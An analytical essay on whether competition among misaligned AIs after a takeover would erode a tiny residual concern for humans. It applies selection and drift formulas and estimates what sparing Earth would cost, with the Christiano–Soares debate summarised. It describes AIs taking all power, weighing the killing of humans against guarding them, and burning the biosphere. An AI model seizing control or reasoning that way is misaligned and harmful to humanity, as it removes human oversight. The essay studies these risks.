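# How strongly selection would act against an AI's small concern for humans

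## The question and the population genetics behind it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. People who study the risks of advanced AI often discuss a scenario called AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs hold all effective power and humans can no longer stop or correct them. What happens to humans then depends on the AIs' goals. Nearly any large project needs energy and raw materials, which the Earth and its sunlight supply. An AI with no concern for people would have a reason to take these resources and no reason to leave any for humans.

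But the AIs might care slightly about humans. Suppose some of them have a residual concern, meaning they would spend a tiny share of what they own, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, on keeping existing humans alive. That could be enough, because they might own a great deal. A common guess is that such AIs would build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that catches most of its light. Later they could spread through the reachable universe, the galaxies that probes leaving now could get to before the expansion of space carries them out of range.

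These AIs would also make more AIs. An AI that copies itself, designs a successor or sends out a probe passes on its goals more or less accurately. The AI and everything that inherits those goals form a lineage. Only some lineages would have the residual concern. If lineages compete for the same stars and asteroids, one that devotes a little of its resources to humans has slightly less for growth, and its share of the total could shrink towards nothing over many rounds of expansion.

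If the concern lasts, a takeover could leave humanity alive, though with very little of the universe. If competition removes it, the AIs' goals no longer protect humans, and people survive only as long as getting rid of them is not worth the effort.

Population genetics, the branch of biology that tracks how traits become common or rare, has long studied how fast a slightly disadvantageous trait disappears. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) lists three features that models of evolving populations rest on, which are reproduction with inheritance, natural selection, and mutation. AIs that copy themselves could have all three. Unlike bacteria, they might also foresee selection and act to prevent it. The standard formulas leave this out, so they describe what happens without such intervention.

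### How selection changes the odds

A generation here is one round in which AIs make successors or found new colonies. Suppose that in each generation, lineages without the concern multiply by some factor w, and lineages with it multiply by a slightly smaller factor, w(1 − s). The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which the concern reduces a lineage's growth factor. If s is 0.01, lineages with the concern multiply by a factor 1% smaller each generation.

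Now take the odds of the trait, the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. After one generation the top of that fraction has grown by w(1 − s) and the bottom by w. The w cancels, and the odds have shrunk by the factor (1 − s). The same thing happens in every later generation, so after t of them

odds(t) = odds(0) × (1 − s)^t

For small s, ln(1 − s) is very nearly −s, so the right-hand side becomes approximately odds(0) × e^(−st). The odds halve when e^(−st) = 1/2, which takes t = ln 2 / s, or about 0.69/s generations. This time does not depend on how fast the AI population as a whole is growing, because w dropped out.

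When s is 1%, the odds that a lineage has the concern halve about every 69 generations. If half the lineages have it at the start (odds of 1 to 1), a third have it after 69 generations, a fifth after 138, and about one in a thousand after 690. The halving time is inversely proportional to s, so it is about 690,000 generations when s is one in a million, 690 million when s is one in a billion, and 690 billion when s is one in a trillion.

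Biologists use the rule in this form to measure selection. Fruit flies carry a bacterium, *Wolbachia*, that mothers pass to their offspring, so it copies with little mixing, as an AI lineage would. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* tracked the frequencies of competing *Wolbachia* variants in fly populations exposed to a virus at generations 0, 5, 10 and 20, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds. The slope gave a selection coefficient of about 0.26 against the losing variants. At that rate their odds halve in under three generations, and by generation 20 a single group of variants had taken over. A disadvantage this large is easy to detect in a laboratory, but one of a billionth would not show up in any experiment of this kind.

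AIs may not have distinct generations, but s can be defined without them. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines s for an asexual population as the difference between the growth rates of two types, so it is measured per unit of time. If lineages without the concern expand by 5% a year and lineages with it by 4.9%, then s is about 0.001 per year and the odds of having the concern halve in roughly 690 years. Because s measures the effect on growth, a lineage that gives a billionth of its resources to humans has an s of a billionth only if its growth falls in proportion to what it gives away, which it might not.

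### Drift and effective population size

The odds formula describes a population large enough for luck to cancel out. In a smaller one, luck also changes the shares. A probe might hit a rock, or a colony might land in a poor system, for reasons unrelated to its lineage's concern for humans. This random change, which biologists call drift, would move the share of lineages with the concern up and down even if the concern put them at no disadvantage.

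The Wright-Fisher model is the usual way to estimate how much a trait's share of a population changes by chance. It holds the population at a fixed number N and replaces everyone in each generation. As Park and colleagues describe it, each member of the new generation is assigned a parent at random from the old one, with fitter parents slightly more likely to be picked. Some parents get several offspring and some get none. If a share p of the population has a trait, chance alone typically changes that share by about √(p(1 − p)/N) in one generation. Starting from a half share, that is 5 percentage points in a population of 100, half a point in a population of 10,000, and far too little to notice in a population of a trillion.

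Selection lowers the share by about s × p(1 − p) per generation, which is a quarter of a percentage point when s is 1% and p is one half. In the population of 100, the change due to chance in a single generation is twenty times as large. Selection matters more over many generations because it pushes in the same direction every time, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of generations. Random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number.

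Over roughly N generations, drift can carry a trait's frequency anywhere from 0 to 100%, and by the end one trait has usually taken over or come close. In that time, selection multiplies the odds of the disfavored trait by about e^(−Ns). If Ns is 0.01, that factor is 0.99, and the outcome is a matter of luck. If Ns is 10, the factor is about 1 in 22,000, and luck has little effect. The changeover comes where Ns is around 1. Below that, a trait is effectively neutral because chance outweighs its disadvantage.

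The N in these expressions is the effective population size, the number of competing lineages that would show the same amount of drift as the real population. *The Case for Junk DNA* notes that it is typically much lower than the number of individuals in a species. The same could easily be true of AIs. If a thousand AIs exist but chance picks ten of them to found the next round of colonies, the population drifts as if it had about ten members. A million copies that succeed or fail together, because they share an owner or a piece of hardware, also count for much less than a million.

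### Kimura's formula

The geneticist Motoo Kimura turned this comparison into an exact probability in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962). He calculated how likely a trait that starts in a share p of the population is to reach fixation, which means that every member has it.

Call the answer u(p). What happens next depends only on the present share and not on how the population got there, so u(p) must equal the average of u over all the shares that might follow one generation later. When the steps are small, that requirement becomes a differential equation:

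M × u′ + (V/2) × u″ = 0

Here M is the average change in the share per generation and V is the variance of that change. A trait that nobody has cannot spread and a trait that everybody has is already fixed, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Kimura worked out his examples for sexually reproducing organisms with two copies of each gene, and pointed out that the general result also holds for organisms with one copy and for plants that reproduce asexually. For organisms that copy without mixing, M is s × p(1 − p) and V is p(1 − p)/N, where a positive s now stands for an advantage. The p(1 − p) cancels, u″ equals −2Ns times u′, and the solution is

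u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

One new copy in a population of N has a share of 1/N. Putting that in for p gives the version that geneticists quote most:

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a harmful trait, s enters the formula with a minus sign. If s again stands for the size of the cost, the trait's chance of spreading to the whole population becomes (e^(2s) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1). When Ns is tiny, the numerator is close to 2s and the denominator close to 2Ns, so the chance is about 1/N. Luck alone would give the same result, since each of N equally fit individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone. When Ns is large, the denominator grows exponentially, and each further unit of Ns divides the chance by about seven.

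In biology, the natural starting point is a single new copy, because a mutation first appears in one individual. That may be the wrong starting point for AIs, since the concern could be present in half the lineages at the outset, or in nearly all of them. If it starts in half, the general formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(Ns)), and the table gives both cases.

| N × s | Chance of fixation from one copy, compared with a trait that costs nothing | Chance of fixation from a half share |
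|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.000004% | 0.005% |

When N times s is 0.1, selection barely affects whether the trait survives, and when it is 10, the trait is almost certain to be lost. In between, either outcome is possible, but selection favors loss. A larger starting share makes fixation more likely. For example, a concern that 90% of lineages have at the start still reaches fixation about 79% of the time when N times s is 1.

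If most lineages begin with the concern, the danger is that a lineage without it appears and replaces the rest. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) builds its analysis on an identity that compares this event with its reverse. The chance that a single fitter newcomer takes over a less fit population, divided by the chance that a single less fit newcomer takes over a fitter one, equals e^((N−1)s), where N is the number of lineages and s is the fitness disadvantage of having the concern. With a thousand lineages and a disadvantage of 1%, the ratio is about 22,000, so the concern would disappear and almost never return. With a million lineages and a disadvantage of one billionth, the ratio is 1.001, so a newcomer without the concern would be only 0.1% more likely to take over than a newcomer with it in the opposite situation. Neither ratio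 accounts for how often each kind of newcomer arises, which depends on copying errors.

### The nearly neutral theory

Kimura's formula became important in biology because of a puzzle about evolutionary rates. In 1968, Kimura's *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* used protein comparisons to estimate that a mammal population had replaced one DNA letter with another roughly every two years. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of the field, had estimated that evolution ordinarily replaced about one gene every 300 generations. Kimura calculated that if selection were driving replacements at the faster rate, it would cause more deaths and lost offspring than any mammal species could sustain. He concluded that most of the replacements must be neutral or nearly so. The probability that such a mutation becomes fixed is roughly its starting frequency, as in the small-Ns limit of his formula.

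Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, published "Slightly deleterious mutant substitutions in evolution" in *Nature* in 1973. Sridhar (2020) recounts in *Revisiting Ohta 1973* that Ohta extended the neutral theory to slightly harmful mutations and studied how weak selection and drift interact. This is the part of population genetics closest to an AI's residual concern for humans, a trait that is slightly bad for the lineage that has it. In Ohta's nearly neutral theory, a mutation's fate can depend on population size. A mutation that reduces fitness by one part in ten thousand is effectively neutral in a population of a thousand, but selection reliably removes it in a population of a million.

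Biologists put the boundaries in slightly different places. According to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection determines the outcome where N times s is far above 10, chance determines it where the product is far below 1, and both matter in between. In *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022) treat as a central tenet of the field that selection cannot eradicate a harmful variant that reduces fitness by less than 1/N in a population whose members carry one copy of each gene. They call this threshold the drift barrier.

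Ohta's theory predicts that small populations should accumulate slightly harmful changes. Researchers often test this in endosymbionts, microbes that live inside a host, and the endosymbiont study found more of the drastic kind of protein change across the whole genome. The evidence from Lynch and colleagues is closer to the AI case because it concerns growth itself. They collected maximum growth rates for 934 taxa. Among bacteria that feed on organic matter, larger species grow faster, but among organisms with a cell nucleus that feed the same way, growth falls roughly as body mass to the power −0.2. They hypothesize that larger organisms of this second kind have smaller effective populations, so mutations that each slow growth very slightly fall below the drift barrier and accumulate. The effect of population size is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changes with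 body size. If they are right, though, selection has for hundreds of millions of years failed to remove mutations that slightly slow growth.

### Where the formula can mislead

Kimura's formula assumes the Wright-Fisher model of reproduction, but the choice of model matters little here. In the main alternative, the Moran model, one individual dies and one reproduces at each step, so generations overlap. That is arguably closer to how AIs would replace each other. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) covers both models with one equation, in which the fraction of the population replaced at each step can take any value. Moving from one model to the other changes the exponent by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about an AI's concern for humans, where a billionth and a trillionth are both plausible guesses.

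Constant population size is a more serious assumption, because AIs spreading through space would be multiplying. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* reviews earlier models in which the population grows steadily. In a large population of constant size, the probability that a single fitter newcomer takes over is at most about twice its advantage. In the growth models it can be higher, because a new lineage has fewer opportunities to die out by accident while it is still rare. Growth would therefore make it easier for a lineage that has dropped its concern for humans to survive early on. The odds formula does not need correcting, since overall growth cancels out of it.

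Chance events can also affect all carriers of a trait at once, and then a large population gives less protection than the formula suggests. In the last part of his 1962 paper, Kimura let the selection coefficient fluctuate at random from one generation to the next. He found that even in an infinite population, a trait that is favourable on average can fail if the variance of the fluctuations is more than twice the average advantage. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance and the trait starts in 1% of the population. It takes over only about 3% of the time, whereas a steady advantage of any size would have made success almost certain.

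When s is tiny, this condition is easy to meet. If a lineage gains a billionth per generation by dropping the concern, then good or bad luck of around a hundredth of a percent per generation reproduces the proportions of Kimura's example, provided the luck affects carriers as a group. But fluctuations that small would need something like a hundred million generations to move the shares very far.

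### Whether selection has time to act

*Longevity and the drift barrier* points out that in a hypothetical infinite population, a harmful mutation could never reach fixation, however slightly it reduced fitness. One might conclude that AIs numerous enough to fill the reachable universe would inevitably lose their concern for humans. If a trillion lineages competed and this concern reduced fitness by a billionth, N times s would be 1,000, far above any version of the threshold.

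N times s determines whether selection outweighs chance, and so which trait would prevail given enough time, but not how quickly. How far selection has got by a given date depends on s times t, where t is the number of generations so far, because the odds are multiplied by e^(−st). After a million generations with s at one billionth, s times t is 0.001 and the odds are still 99.9% of their starting value. Park and colleagues give about 2 ln(N)/s generations as the time for a single advantageous mutant to displace everyone else, which is 55 billion generations with these numbers.

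Selection can also be ineffective because there are too few lineages, even when there is plenty of time. Suppose ten lineages compete for a thousand generations and the concern reduces fitness by 1%. N times s is only 0.1, and drift usually fixes one trait or the other within a few tens of generations, long before selection has had much effect. A concern that starts in five of the ten lineages ends up in all of them about 47% of the time and is lost the other 53%, so a concern can be effectively neutral and still disappear. The odds formula alone, with s times t equal to 10, predicts instead that the concern will have all but vanished by the end of the thousand generations.

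Selection dependably removes the concern only if both products are well above 1. If s times t is small and the number of generations is small compared with N, neither selection nor drift has changed the shares much, and the concern is about as common as it was when the AIs took over.

Adding lineages raises N times s but doesn't change s times t. It also lengthens the time to complete removal, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has further to fall before the last carrier is gone. Going from half the population to a single carrier takes about ln(N)/s generations. With a selective disadvantage of 1%, that is roughly 690 generations for a thousand lineages and 2,800 for a trillion.

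## What it would cost to spare Earth, sunlight and humanity

To interpret a selection coefficient of a billionth or a trillionth, we need to estimate how much AIs would give up by sparing humanity. They would lose some sunlight, raw material and time, and they would have to make sure that humans stayed harmless. We can estimate the sunlight and material well from basic physics. The lost time would far outweigh everything else once the AIs could reach other galaxies, but estimating it means guessing how an AI-run economy would grow.

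### Sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has traveled a distance d it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometers and is 149.6 million kilometers from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put that output at 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so about 1.7 × 10^17 watts reach Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same share in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) to argue that AIs indifferent to humans would not give up even this much.

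Human bodies need far less than that. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, gives a figure of 100 watts per person (on the page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*). At that rate, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth and two parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output.

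Those 800 gigawatts are only the energy in the food. Crops store around 1% of the light that falls on them, and people also need warmth, clean air and water. If we allow 10 kilowatts per person, a hundred times the metabolic figure, the total is about 2 × 10^−13 of the Sun's output, or a fifth of a trillionth. A full trillionth would provide 48 kilowatts for every person alive, and a billionth would provide 48 megawatts each.

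### Lost light and waste heat

The 4.5 × 10^−10 figure covers only the light that lands on Earth. A Dyson swarm with a gap for Earth would lose more light, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and full sunlight requires a clear path from every part of the Sun's face. Armstrong and Sandberg's design puts the collectors at Mercury's distance, 58 million kilometers from the Sun, where the rays running from the Sun's face to Earth span about 860,000 kilometers. A gap that wide takes up 1.4 × 10^−5 of the swarm and lets out about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives.

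The AIs could recover most of the excess with more collectors farther out. They could also block the Sun completely and light Earth with lamps. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power. At that rate, perfectly efficient lamps would use about 1.4 × 10^−9 of the Sun's output, three times Earth's natural share.

The gap would also have to move. As the book's supplement points out, collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to orbit faster than Earth does, so the ones blocking Earth's sunlight would always be changing. Every tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, so the AIs couldn't just leave that plane empty. Each collector would have to turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. That seems possible, but the AIs would have to build and maintain a system to do it.

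Waste heat is a bigger problem than lost light. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, explains that a swarm must radiate away all the energy it consumes as heat, except what it sends out in another form such as radio waves. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit therefore gives off about as much power as the Sun, but as infrared. If it radiates evenly in all directions, Earth receives its usual sunlight through the gap and roughly the same power again as heat. A planet's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling the power raises the temperature by 19%, which for Earth is nearly 50 °C before the oceans and atmosphere react. The supplement says that the infrared "would cook Earth" unless the AIs aimed it carefully.

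Moving the swarm outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth, but it would surround the planet with warm solar panels instead of cold space. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would need artificial temperature control. A complete swarm would warm Earth by about 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also calculated that a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

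The AIs probably wouldn't have to stop at 4% to protect Earth. If they did, they would give up 96% of the Sun's output, about two billion times what Earth receives. But Peters chose that size because of how much silicon the Solar System has, and a full swarm could have radiators that point away from Earth, or a filter near Earth that blocks infrared and lets visible light through. Any estimate of the resources either would take is a guess, though Earth takes up less than a billionth of the sky as seen from the Sun.

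### Earth as raw material

AIs that spare Earth also give up its rock, water and living things. Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, or three millionths of the Sun's, so the AIs give up a far larger share of the Solar System's matter than of its sunlight. The supplement suggests that AIs could turn Earth's matter into probes and boil off the oceans to cool their computers.

An AI might not need Earth's material, however. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, half of Mercury's mass is enough to surround the Sun with mirrors half a millimeter thick, which they regard as ample. The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Each new batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, and the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Material is also easier to lift from Mercury than from Earth because Mercury's gravity is weaker. A kilogram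 needs about 9 megajoules to escape from Mercury's surface, compared with 63 from Earth's. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the total mass of the probes for other galaxies as insignificant next to that of the swarm of mirrors.

An AI could burn living things for energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he has not checked this in years. If that figure holds for the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would supply as much energy as ten days of Earth's sunlight. A complete Dyson swarm collects that much in 0.4 milliseconds. But AIs would not have a swarm at the start, and Soares argues that extra energy early on would let them expand sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise become unreachable. The biosphere's value to them therefore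 depends on how much they would gain by expanding sooner.

### What a delay costs

AIs that want to keep Earth livable would have to limit their industry on its surface, mainly because of heat. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up warming its surroundings, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) notes that power brought down from space would warm a planet further. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts today, while Earth absorbs around 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. An economy using a hundred times as much energy as today's would add 1% to that and warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, and one using two thousand times as much would warm it by about 12 °C. Energy use would reach the first level after about seven doublings and the second after only four more. AIs with no concern for humans could keep expanding on Earth's surface past that point and leave when it suited them. Those that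 wanted to keep it livable would have to move heavy industry into space earlier, which would probably delay them somewhat.

Estimates of the delay are guesses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would slow the AIs by "more like a month than a year", or by hours or days if growth were as abrupt as people at MIRI tend to expect. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the slowdown is probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither gives a calculation. Greenblatt had read earlier discussions of the question, so the two estimates may not be independent.

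Turning a month into a share of the universe takes only arithmetic. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth now at the speed of light could reach places up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and that this radius shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

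Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. The loss over one month is a twelfth as large, 1.5 × 10^−11, or about a quarter of a galaxy. The proportion hardly changes for slower probes, because at half the speed of light the reachable radius is half as large and shrinks half as fast.

An AI willing to give up a billionth of the reachable universe could therefore accept a delay of about five and a half years, and one willing to give up a trillionth could accept two days. If keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by a month, as Christiano estimates, a billionth is easily enough and a trillionth is too little, unless the AI finds a way to keep people alive with less delay.

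A delay also leaves stars burning for longer before anyone collects their light. For a star with ten billion years left, a month is 8 × 10^−12 of its remaining life, and including this loss would raise the total by about half. It may not matter much to advanced AIs, because stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, according to Ord, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

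The yearly figure of 1.8 × 10^−10 also fits a cruder argument. Pablo and Leo argue in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that, because the cosmos is about 10 billion years old, we shouldn't expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value per year.

Ord's calculation assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, has a constant density. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) describes evidence from a large galaxy survey, combined with other data, that the density is changing, at a significance of about three sigma. In the model that fits those data, dark energy was densest several billion years ago and has been thinning out since. If that continued, the expansion might stop accelerating, and even fewer galaxies would move out of reach during a delay.

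Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that would count a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million. Even a slightly impatient AI would fall under this exception. If it valued resources 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would count a month's delay as a loss of 0.08%, which is 55 million times the share of galaxies lost. The estimate also assumes that nobody else claims the galaxies in the meantime, and an AI with rivals could lose far more in a month.

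### Guarding against humans

Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real problem for the first. He thinks taking humanity apart would be much easier than monitoring people who are trying to evade monitoring.

Christiano accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he thinks a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by it. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, who has written on advanced AI for many years, proposed giving every human several superintelligent AI police, who could also staff the human habitat and run its infrastructure. He said they would use little energy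 compared with human bodies, and so far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources.

These are guesses too, but they look reasonable once the AIs can use the Sun's energy. A trillionth of its output is 48 kilowatts per person, enough to run four or five of today's eight-chip AI servers for each person alive. Shulman's comparison with human metabolism depends on much better hardware, since several superintelligences would have to run on a few hundred watts. But even if the guards needed a hundred times more power than he estimates, a trillionth of the Sun's output would be enough.

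Soares's argument is stronger for the first years after a takeover. The same 48 kilowatts per person adds up to about thirty times the power humanity uses today, which AIs couldn't supply while they still depended on Earth for energy. They would need a method that used less power, such as guarding chip factories and data centers instead of individuals, and it would have to work while they were at their weakest.

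Any risk that remains after guarding against humans adds to the AIs' expected loss. If humans still had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everything the AIs had, the expected loss would be a billionth of the total, about 66 times the loss from a month's delay. Christiano's position therefore holds only if the risk is well below one in a billion. He says it would be, but it's hard to see how anyone could check such a small probability in advance.

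### Shelters and uploads

Greenblatt compares three ways AIs could keep humans alive, only one of which preserves Earth's environment. That option would take the most resources, but he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of what the AIs eventually have. Keeping people in shelters while the AIs boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, would take the least, about a trillionth of the AIs' eventual resources by his estimate and possibly less.

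These numbers are guesses, mostly about delay. His billionth for a preserved Earth allows five and a half years of delay, far more than the month he estimates. A trillionth allows two days, which may be enough if the AIs could scan everyone without delaying their industry.

Sheltering or uploading everyone would take very little material. If each person in a shelter got 1,000 tonnes of structure, air, water and soil, eight billion people would need about a billionth of Earth's mass, or 24 billionths of Mercury's. Uploads would need even less. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain. Records of all eight billion brains would weigh about 130 grams at the storage density they give for a diamond that stores data in two kinds of carbon atom, and seven kilograms at the density of DNA. Running the uploads would also take power, but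 probably no more than the shelters would.

The options that use fewer resources give people less. Shelters would save human lives, but nearly everything else on Earth would be lost. Greenblatt counts uploading people as killing them if they did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. An AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on humans might therefore choose an option that many humans would not regard as survival.

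### The costs side by side

The table compares these costs with four levels of wealth. Ord estimates the available power at about 2 × 10^17 watts from a planet like Earth, 4 × 10^26 from a star like the Sun, 4 × 10^37 from the galaxy and 4 × 10^46 from everything within reach. The table compares Earth's matter with the mass of the stars, and a delay with the starlight still to come or, in the last column, the galaxies still within reach.

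| Cost | Planet | Star | Galaxy | Reachable universe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that lands on Earth | all | 5 × 10^−10 | 4 × 10^−21 | 4 × 10^−30 | Calculation |
| Light lost through a gap at Mercury's distance, with none recovered | – | 1 × 10^−5 | 1 × 10^−16 | 1 × 10^−25 | Calculation |
| Earth's matter | all | 3 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−17 | about 10^−27 | Calculation |
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 5 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−26 | 2 × 10^−35 | Calculation |
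| Shelters at 10 kilowatts per person | 5 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−13 | 2 × 10^−24 | 2 × 10^−33 | Calculation from an assumed power |
| Guards at 48 kilowatts per person | 2 × 10^−3 | 1 × 10^−12 | 1 × 10^−23 | 1 × 10^−32 | Calculation from an assumed power |
| One month's delay | 2 × 10^−11 | 2 × 10^−11 | 1 × 10^−11 | 2 × 10^−11 | Calculation from a guessed delay |
| Preserved Earth, all costs (Greenblatt) | – | – | – | under 10^−9 | Guess |
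| Uploads, all costs (Greenblatt) | – | – | – | about 10^−12 | Guess |

Most of the losses are fixed amounts, so their share shrinks each time the AIs move up a level, usually by a factor of a billion or more. The share for Earth's matter shrinks by a factor of only about 330,000 between planet and star, because the Sun is that many times as heavy as Earth. The share lost to delay stays roughly the same at every level, because AIs that start a month late are a month late everywhere. For AIs confined to the Solar System, the lost light and Earth's matter are the larger losses. For AIs that expect to spread across the reachable universe, the delay is at least a hundred trillion times as large as any other loss calculated in the table, which is why Christiano and Greenblatt both treat it as the main one. Their total loss is therefore only as reliable an estimate as the guess of one month. If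 the delay were a year, the share lost would be twelve times as large, but still less than a billionth.

### From resources to fitness

Selection acts against spending on humans only if that spending takes resources away from growth, so none of these shares is itself a selection coefficient (s). Suppose a lineage puts 90% of its income into expansion and uses the other 10% for whatever else it values. If what it spends on humans comes out of the 10%, it expands exactly as fast as a rival that also puts 90% into expansion but spends the rest on something else, and s is zero.

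Now suppose that the lineage reinvests everything, so that whatever it spends on humans does come out of growth. It multiplies by a factor w in each generation, and diverting a share c of its income lowers its growth rate by the same fraction. The factor falls from w to w^(1−c), which equals w × e^(−c ln w). For a small c this gives

s ≈ c × ln w

If the lineage doubles in each generation, giving up a billionth of its income produces a selection coefficient, s, of about 0.7 billionths. If it grows a thousandfold per generation, s is about 7 billionths. In both cases s is about the same size as the share of income given up, at least as long as income limits growth.

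Often something other than sunlight will limit the AIs' growth. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes with small 30-gram payloads to every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output. The probes would then spend millions or billions of years in flight. If the AIs left Earth its share of the sunlight during those six hours, which is 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output, the launch would take about 10 microseconds longer. At Ord's rate of loss, that delay would put about 6 × 10^−23 of the reachable universe out of reach.

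The strength of selection also depends on how often the concern slows a lineage's growth. The odds formula multiplies by (1 − s) in every generation, which assumes that the disadvantage recurs each time. A month's delay at the start happens only once. If it makes a lineage smaller by a fraction of 1.5 × 10^−11, the odds fall by that fraction and then stay there, however many generations follow. Selection would keep acting against the concern only if the concern kept slowing growth in colonies that may be billions of light-years from the nearest human.

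## The case that the concern would survive

If sparing humans slows a lineage only once, and only near the Sun, selection has very little to act on. Christiano takes a view close to this in his exchange with Soares. He was defending the claim that an AI might care about people just enough to make a trivial effort on their behalf. He called this kindness and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI's share would be under a trillionth. He thought humans would collectively spend well over a millionth.

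Christiano argued that competition can't settle this disagreement, because the selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness is "~trivial". The answer depends instead on which goals AIs start with. Those goals depend on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to produce some goals more readily than others when many would fit the training data equally well.

The odds formula supports him for effects this small. Suppose human kindness had always reduced people's number of descendants by a millionth per generation. Over the roughly 12,000 generations our species has existed, the odds of having the trait would have fallen by about 1.2%, so natural selection could hardly have removed it. If the reduction were a trillionth, the pressure would be a million times weaker.

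Soares's replies mostly did not address this point. He doubted that an AI would care about people in a way they would want, since it could satisfy human preferences by granting wishes that ruin the people who make them. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. The two men disagreed about what AIs would come to care about, but hardly at all about whether competition would later eliminate the concern.

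### When training would remove it

Christiano found one argument about selection compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very smart, and if it had kept shaping them as they got smarter, they might have stopped being so kind. AI developers, by contrast, keep training their systems as the systems get smarter. Christiano answered that this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in the training tasks. But he agreed that if developers trained an AI for long enough on cases where kindness was a significant liability, it would eventually stop being kind.

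This concession fits his main claim, because a significant liability is much larger than a billionth. Training adjusts one system instead of choosing among many lineages, so the odds formula doesn't strictly apply, but the sizes are still worth comparing. If ignoring harm to bystanders raised an AI's score on a task by 1%, the incentive would be ten million times as strong as one worth a billionth. Christiano thought real training mostly favors kindness, because developers train AIs in settings where being kind to humans is rewarded, and train them to imitate people, who are often kind.

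His concession could matter again after a takeover. AIs would presumably train their own successors, perhaps in simulated contests against rivals. If defending humans were a serious handicap in those contests, training could remove a concern that differences in growth alone would not have removed for millions of generations. If the AIs wanted to prevent this, they could leave humans out of the simulations or check the successors' goals afterwards.

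### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman set out the most detailed version of the case in 2012, by comparing two imaginary civilizations that start colonizing space from neighboring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at close to the maximum speed and wait to create happy people until their probes had arrived at the most distant galaxies they could reach.

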